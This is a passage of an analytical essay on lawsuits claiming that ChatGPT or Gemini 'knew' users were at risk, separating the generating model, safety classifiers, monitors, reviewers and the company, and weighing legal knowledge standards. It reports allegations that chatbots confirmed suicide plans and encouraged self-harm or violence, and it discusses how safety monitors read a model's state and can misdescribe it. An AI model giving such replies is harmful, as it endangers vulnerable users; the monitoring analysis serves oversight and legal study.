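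The generator is the first candidate for having known about the danger, because the description is about its state. It would then have represented the danger without mentioning it. That would not be enough for a belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, which also requires the model to use the representation. If removing the pattern changed neither this reply nor later ones, the generator had information about the user that it did not use, which would be closer to a page that Otto never reads than to something he believes.

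The monitor is like somebody reading Otto's notebook over his shoulder, who learns what Otto has written about the museum but may have no opinion on where the museum is. Its output is direct evidence about the generator and only indirect evidence about the user, because the monitor can misdescribe the generator's estimate and the estimate itself can be wrong. If the monitor described the estimate correctly nine times in ten, and such estimates were correct eight times in ten, both would be right in only about 72% of cases, assuming the errors were independent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so a fluent sentence about a user's despair might partly be elaboration by the model that wrote it. For that reason, they checked their main findings with independent methods.

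The operator gains knowledge from such a monitor in the same way as from any other detector. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute explains that a monitor can prevent harm when its detection triggers an automatic safeguard or leads a person to look at the case. If the description about the dinner conversation leads a reviewer to read the chat and she finds good reason for concern, she may come to know that the user is at risk. If the description prompts the product to add a note to the generator's context, the generator receives in words an estimate it had already made but not expressed, and may then act on it. If the product only stores the description, the company has another unread log entry, though one that is easier to read than a score.

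## What goes wrong when reports and court papers say the chatbot knew

An unread flag can become important after a death, when lawyers and reporters describe what the product registered. They usually make "ChatGPT", "the system" or "OpenAI" the subject of verbs such as "detected" and "knew", and many use the three names interchangeably. This can make a missing connection between two programs look like a decision to harm somebody.

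### Who tracked and who knew

Edelson PC's *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a complaint by the Raines' law firm, switches between different subjects when it describes what was tracked or known. In paragraph 4, Adam's decline follows a pattern that "OpenAI's own systems", meaning its monitoring software, "tracked but never stopped". In paragraph 57, ChatGPT continues a conversation "with full knowledge of Adam's escalating self-harm". In paragraph 155, the "Defendants possessed actual knowledge of specific dangers through their moderation systems". The defendants are three OpenAI companies, Sam Altman, ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors, and the investors are unlikely to have learned anything from a moderation classifier.

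The complaint also contains two conflicting accounts of the generator. According to paragraph 104, ChatGPT gave its harmful answer on the last night "despite recognizing suicidal intent". Paragraph 117 lists among the design defects "conflicting programming directives that suppressed or prevented recognition of suicide planning". Lawyers are allowed to plead alternative accounts, and both could be true of different conversations. But an engineer would need to know which one applied, because failing to recognize danger needs a different repair from recognizing it and answering anyway.

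Reporters also switch what a claim refers to. The Raines allege that "the system had months of context" when Adam sent his last photograph. Courthouse News' *'Suicide coach'* (2025) changed this to "ChatGPT had months of context", which suggests that the generator had access to all those months of conversation as it wrote. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) summarizes the allegation that "OpenAI's systems detected the severity" of the conversations but "it did not terminate" them. "It" could be the company, the chatbot or the monitoring software.

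The lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 have the same problem. The gunman killed two people and wounded six, and prosecutors say the accused, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT for advice. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Claims Journal reports her claim that "the chatbot did not flag or escalate the conversations". Classifiers flag conversations, and routing rules and staff escalate them, unless the operator has given the generator some means of doing so. LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) describes the argument that ChatGPT, "and by extension OpenAI", should have realized where Ikner's messages were leading. The headline of Waagmeester (2026), *Alleged FSU shooter was ‘co-conspiring’ with ChatGPT, new lawsuit alleges*, presents the chatbot as a party to the crime.

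According to Fortune (2026), Joshi said that "OpenAI knew this would happen" and that it had happened before. She most likely meant that the company knew some user would eventually commit such an attack. It could have known that even if nobody there had heard of Ikner.

In the Tumbler Ridge case the name shifts in the other direction, from the chatbot to the monitoring software. Daily Journal's *OpenAI sued over alleged failure to prevent mass shooting* (2026) reports the families' claim that "ChatGPT flagged a potential threat, but company failed to alert authorities", which treats ChatGPT and the company as separate. The law professor Anat Lior makes the same switch when she asks how the law should respond if a chatbot, and not a therapist, is "the entity with foreknowledge of harm". But her main example in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026) is Tumbler Ridge. She notes that classifiers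 flagged those conversations and humans reviewed them, so the reviewers, if anyone, had foreknowledge.

### The same switch in OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's lawyers and spokespeople also speak sometimes about the generator and sometimes about the company. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in the Raine case, the company answered that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. After Joshi sued, the spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that "ChatGPT provided factual responses to questions". Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI later asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it "could not have known what the shooter planned". Pusateri described the generator's replies, while the motion concerns what the company could have found out.

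On December 7, 2026, OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI said ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the generator encouraged her, but not to the charge that employees read her conversations and the company then decided not to call the police.

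These numbers may also hurt OpenAI. A generator that refuses a prompt has usually detected something objectionable in it, so the company could have collected 1,800 signals from the refusals, though some may have had nothing to do with violence. And if OpenAI counts a hundred referrals as part of its care for Adam, it can't easily claim that only the chatbot encountered the distress that prompted them.

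### Where the argument breaks

Behind many of these sentences is an argument with four steps:

1. A component registered that the user was at risk.
2. That component is part of ChatGPT.
3. ChatGPT wrote the harmful reply.
4. Therefore, ChatGPT wrote the harmful reply knowing that the user was at risk.

The meaning of "ChatGPT" changes between the second step and the third. A classifier is part of ChatGPT only if the name covers the whole product, but the generator wrote the reply. Once the components are named, the argument is that the classifier registered the risk and the generator wrote the reply, so the generator knew of the risk. That doesn't follow unless something passed the classifier's result to the generator.

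If we keep the broad meaning throughout and say that the whole stack wrote the reply, the first three steps might all be true. But "knowing" in the conclusion still suggests that the reply was written in spite of the warning. Suppose a hospital's laboratory has a test result showing that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and a doctor who never received the result prescribes her penicillin. The hospital had the result and gave her the drug, but saying that it did so *knowing* she was allergic suggests that somebody disregarded the result, which nobody did. The hospital may still be badly at fault for failing to get the result to the doctor.

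The first step often contains an error too, because a self-harm flag indicates something about a message, not that its writer is at risk.

One version of the argument avoids the shift. On the last night, GPT-4o allegedly acknowledged what Adam intended and confirmed in the same reply that his preparations could work. The Raines attribute both statements to the generator, so this argument doesn't depend on the classifier or the memory system. The claim of "full knowledge" in paragraph 57 is weaker because, although Adam had described earlier attempts to ChatGPT by then, the Raines do not establish how much of that history was in GPT-4o's context for that conversation.

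The defence could also make a faulty argument, which is that no employee read the conversations, so OpenAI did not know what the user planned and therefore *could not* have known. The last step fails if the stored messages would have revealed the plan to anyone who read them. OpenAI's lawyers may have argued something more careful than Law360's summary of their motion, for instance that nothing in Ikner's messages disclosed a plan. A court could check that claim against the transcripts.

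### A better argument against the operator

The Raines' lawyers can drop the claim that ChatGPT knew and still have a serious case about the flags:

1. OpenAI's software flagged many of Adam's messages while he was alive.
2. OpenAI could have connected those flags to something able to act on them, such as a reviewer or an alert to his parents.
3. OpenAI did not connect them.
4. A reasonably careful company would have done so.
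5. Therefore, OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, whether or not anyone there knew about Adam.

Edelson PC comes close to this in paragraph 120, alleging that despite the flags "no safety device ever intervened" to end the conversations, notify his parents or require redirection to human help. Whether the first premise is true depends on when somebody computed the scores. If that happened after his death, the lawyers can still use a weaker premise, that OpenAI had his messages and a classifier capable of flagging them.

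To support the second premise, the Raines point out that ChatGPT already refused to reproduce copyrighted books and blocked an image of a famous person that Adam had requested. This shows that OpenAI could make a product stop. OpenAI's later safety summaries and alerts are better evidence that it could pass on signs of distress, although California's rules of evidence bar plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence.

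The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. Refusing to print song lyrics does a user little harm, but ending a conversation with someone in despair might leave him worse off, and most users flagged only once are probably not in danger. An expert witness could reasonably favour sending repeated flags to a reviewer but oppose cutting users off automatically. It would be useful for a trial to resolve that disagreement, but asking whether "ChatGPT knew" doesn't help to do so.

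### What the confusion costs

Blaming "ChatGPT" for knowing about a danger and not acting doesn't identify which defect OpenAI needed to fix. The generator may have recognized the danger and answered anyway, in which case OpenAI needed to change how it trained the generator. Or another component may have had a warning that never reached the generator, in which case OpenAI needed to connect the two.

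A test result in the Raine complaint could lead readers to look for the wrong defect. Edelson PC cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety tests, and writes that GPT-4o's success rate for "identifying" self-harm instructions was 100% on single prompts but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The tests check whether the model's reply was safe. A model could fail them by recognizing the danger and giving the instructions anyway, so the lower figure is evidence of unsafe replies, but not necessarily of poor detection.

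The remedies that the Raines request would change different parts of the product:

| Requested remedy | What it would change | What it would leave as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of questions about methods that users can't get around | The generator's replies | Flags that nobody reads |
| Automatic end to conversations about self-harm methods | The link from detection to the conversation | Whether any person learns of the danger |
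| Mandatory reports to parents | The link from detection to people outside the company | The generator's replies |
| Age verification | What the product has on record about a user's age | Whether that record affects anything |
| Deletion of models built from minors' chats without safeguards | The generator's weights | The links between components |

The list is broad enough that something on it would probably help no matter which component failed, but a court that granted only one item could easily pick the wrong one. For example, the Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory had already recorded that Adam was 16. If so, the missing step was using his age, which age verification alone would not supply.

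The confusion can also suggest malice. In paragraph 143, the Raines allege that OpenAI showed conscious disregard through design choices that "created a product that accumulated extensive data" about Adam's suicidal thoughts "yet provided him with detailed technical instructions". A person who did both would seem cruel. In a product, memory and logs may accumulate the data while a generator without most of it writes the instructions. Its designers may still have been reckless, but the evidence for that has to come from what they knew and decided.

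A company can also benefit when its critics blame the chatbot. "The chatbot did not flag or escalate the conversations" makes it sound as if the program neglected to escalate them, but employees decided which scores would open a case, who would read it and what the generator could do in an emergency. LegalReader's phrase "and by extension OpenAI" wrongly derives the company's duty from the chatbot's, since software has no duty to realize anything.

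### Whose knowledge the law asks about

Under American law, courts mostly ask what a company or its people really knew (*actual* knowledge) or should have known (*constructive* knowledge), and the requirement varies by claim.

| Claim in the Raine case | Knowledge required | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect (strict liability) | None | Nobody's |
| Failure to warn (strict liability) | A danger that was known or knowable from the science of the time | The manufacturer's |
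| Negligence, including negligent failure to warn | What a reasonably careful company would have known or foreseen | OpenAI's |
| Punitive damages based on malice | An intention to injure, or conscious disregard of people's safety | An officer, director or managing agent |

The two claims about warnings concern the product's dangers to users in general. Paragraph 155 is mostly about such dangers, and its evidence includes Altman's remark that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". The Raines could therefore win on failure to warn even if nobody at OpenAI had ever heard of their son. The eight state attorneys general who sued in October 2026 are in a similar position, because their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

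Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, which the Raines cite, a corporation pays punitive damages for malice only if somebody senior was responsible for it or approved it. A flag in a log does not meet that standard, but an email might if it showed that an executive acknowledged that flagged teenagers were getting no help and decided to leave things that way.

The law normally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in doing their jobs, and some American courts add together what several employees know separately. These rules apply to people, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, takes the view that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. The law therefore does not automatically treat a company as knowing what a classifier flagged, although the flag can be strong evidence of what the company should have found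 out.

The main precedent for a duty to act on such information is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman and later did so. Lior explains that under the California Supreme Court's decision, therapists who conclude, or *should have* concluded, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect any identifiable person at risk. Lior counts 29 states with a mandatory duty of this kind. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI argues in the Tumbler Ridge cases that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn".

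Lior favours a narrow duty for AI companies, limited to conversations that their classifiers flag, and sees reasons to extend it to self-harm. Her example is *Gavalas v. Google*, which a father filed in March 2026 after his son's suicide. He alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to die, and that Google never restricted the account although it received 38 flags for sensitive content in five weeks. Lior concludes that Google had "ample warning signs". The flags are not evidence that anyone at Google knew about the son, but under a standard like the one in *Tarasoff* his father would not have to prove that anyone did.

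Lior also warns that a broad duty could encourage companies to stop monitoring, since they would have no duty to act on what they never learned. She expects courts to reject this as willful blindness. The argument about unconnected flags also needs a rule against willful blindness, because a company could otherwise make the first premise false by switching off its classifier.

### A trading program and an airline's chatbot

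In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when a program acts with nobody watching. B2C2 used its own software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side cut the exchange off from outside prices. B2C2's program then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, because its programmer had set an extreme fallback price for times when there were too few orders on the exchange. Quoine cancelled the trades, and when B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had traded by mistake and B2C2 knew it.

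Because the program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote it until the trades, rather than asking what the program knew. They asked whether he had expected that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had done neither, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who saw those trades would have thought, and he believed such a trader would have recognized a serious error at once.

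This reasoning is hard to apply to a generator, because GPT-4o's behaviour came from training and no programmer wrote a rule for Adam's messages. The trial judge in *Quoine* had also suggested that the answer might differ for a program with something like a mind of its own. The reasoning suits a product's routing rules much better, because people write those. A court could ask whether the engineers who decided where self-harm flags would go knew that some flagged users would be suicidal teenagers and that nobody would read the flags. Under Mance's approach, the court would instead ask what a sensible reviewer would have concluded from the messages, which is close to constructive knowledge.

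*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the usual authority against treating a chatbot as a separate party. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the reduced fare after buying his ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow that. When he sought a refund, Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

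The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a failure to take reasonable care but not an intention to mislead. Moffatt won because the airline was responsible for the chatbot's words. The tribunal therefore did not have to decide whether the chatbot or anyone at the airline knew the answer was wrong, or whether the chatbot's "knowledge" could be attributed to the company.

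### What the 2026 rulings decided

The 2026 rulings reported in these cases do not decide what a provider knew about a user. Most concern procedure:

- In April, according to Courthouse News, Judge Richard Seeborg considered whether a federal suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg should give way to a similar case in state court.
- Also in April, Judge Harold Kahn temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep the account of Jane Doe's alleged stalker locked, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports.
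- Around the start of December, a federal judge refused to seal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations as a whole and allowed only narrow redactions.

Kahn could protect Doe without finding that OpenAI knew anything in 2025, because Doe's lawsuit had by then informed the company of the danger. The sealing decision may matter most for later findings about knowledge, since the conversations will show what the generator received and how it replied, though not what reviewers told the company's leaders.

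### Three defences of the shorthand

People often name a whole when they mean one of its parts, as when they say that the White House denied a report or that a car knows its door is open. Nobody is misled, because the press officer who issued the denial speaks for the White House and the sensor in the door is wired to the warning light. The shorthand becomes risky when a sentence refers to two parts that may not be connected. Readers can test such a sentence by naming the component that each half refers to. Lior writes that OpenAI disclosed "it was aware of concerning behavior" by the Tumbler Ridge shooter. This passes, because employees discussed her account before deciding that it did not pose an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others, which was their threshold for reporting it to the police. "ChatGPT replied with full knowledge" fails if the knowledge came from flags that never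 reached the model that wrote the reply.

Consumers do encounter a single product. Adam could not tell which program had produced what he saw, and nobody should expect a teenager to care. Under one California product liability test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, regardless of which part failed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, Judge Anne Conway ruled in 2025 that the Character AI app could count as a product. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, notes that she also allowed claims against Google as the maker of a component part. A consumer can thus sue over one product while the court still considers who made each part. The consumer's experience of one product is a strong reason to hold somebody responsible for the whole, but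 not a reason to think the whole has a single mind. If a car's dashboard light works but its brakes fail, the owner can recover damages for one defective car without proving that the car knew about the fault.

The most serious worry is that separating the components helps companies escape blame. Air Canada tried to do this, and in *Garcia*, Google complained that most of the claims against it treated all the defendants "as if they were one entity". At the start of a case, only the operator has the records that would show which component failed, so it would be unfair to throw out a family's complaint because it refers vaguely to "OpenAI's systems". Conway let Garcia's complaint proceed although she found it "not a model of clarity". But once the records are available, continuing to use the vague name mainly protects whoever made the bad decision.

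Naming the components can also strengthen the case against a company. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, the complaint asserts that "OpenAI knew this user was dangerous", then alleges that safety systems deactivated the man's account and employees later restored it. The second statement is more damaging because it identifies a decision someone made. Nathan Mubasher, a lawyer commenting on the case for Daily Journal, found the reactivation more striking than anything the AI did. He called it "an institutional decision made by a human being with full information" and "significantly harder to defend". The emails Doe quotes cannot establish "full information", but Mubasher is right that a jury will find it easier to judge an employee's choice than a chatbot's state of mind.

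Companies may also prefer to be treated as one entity for some purposes and several for others. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* summarizes a filing in which the Florida widow argues that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct. If OpenAI wants a court to treat ChatGPT's replies as the company's own protected speech, it will have to explain how it could have been unable to know what the conversation was about. The two positions are compatible, since a newspaper can print a letter that its owner has never read, but the court should ask which component or person each position describes.

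### Three sentences rewritten

OpenAI already writes more precisely when it wants to. Its announcement of trusted contacts, which Rinkerman quotes, promises an alert if "our automated systems and trained reviewers detect" a serious concern. Lawyers and reporters could do the same:

- **"With full knowledge of Adam's escalating self-harm, ChatGPT engaged" in a conversation about suicide.** Rewritten: "GPT-4o continued a conversation about suicide with a user who had told it about earlier attempts, though the family has not established how many of those messages were in its context."
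- **"The chatbot did not flag or escalate the conversations."** Rewritten: "According to the lawsuit, OpenAI's classifiers did not flag the conversations, and its routing rules did not send them to a human reviewer."
- **OpenAI "could not have known what the shooter planned".** Rewritten: "OpenAI argues that none of its employees knew of the plan, and that a reviewer who read every message the generator received would not have discovered it."

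The last rewrite commits OpenAI to more than the original does, because a jury could read the same messages and disagree.
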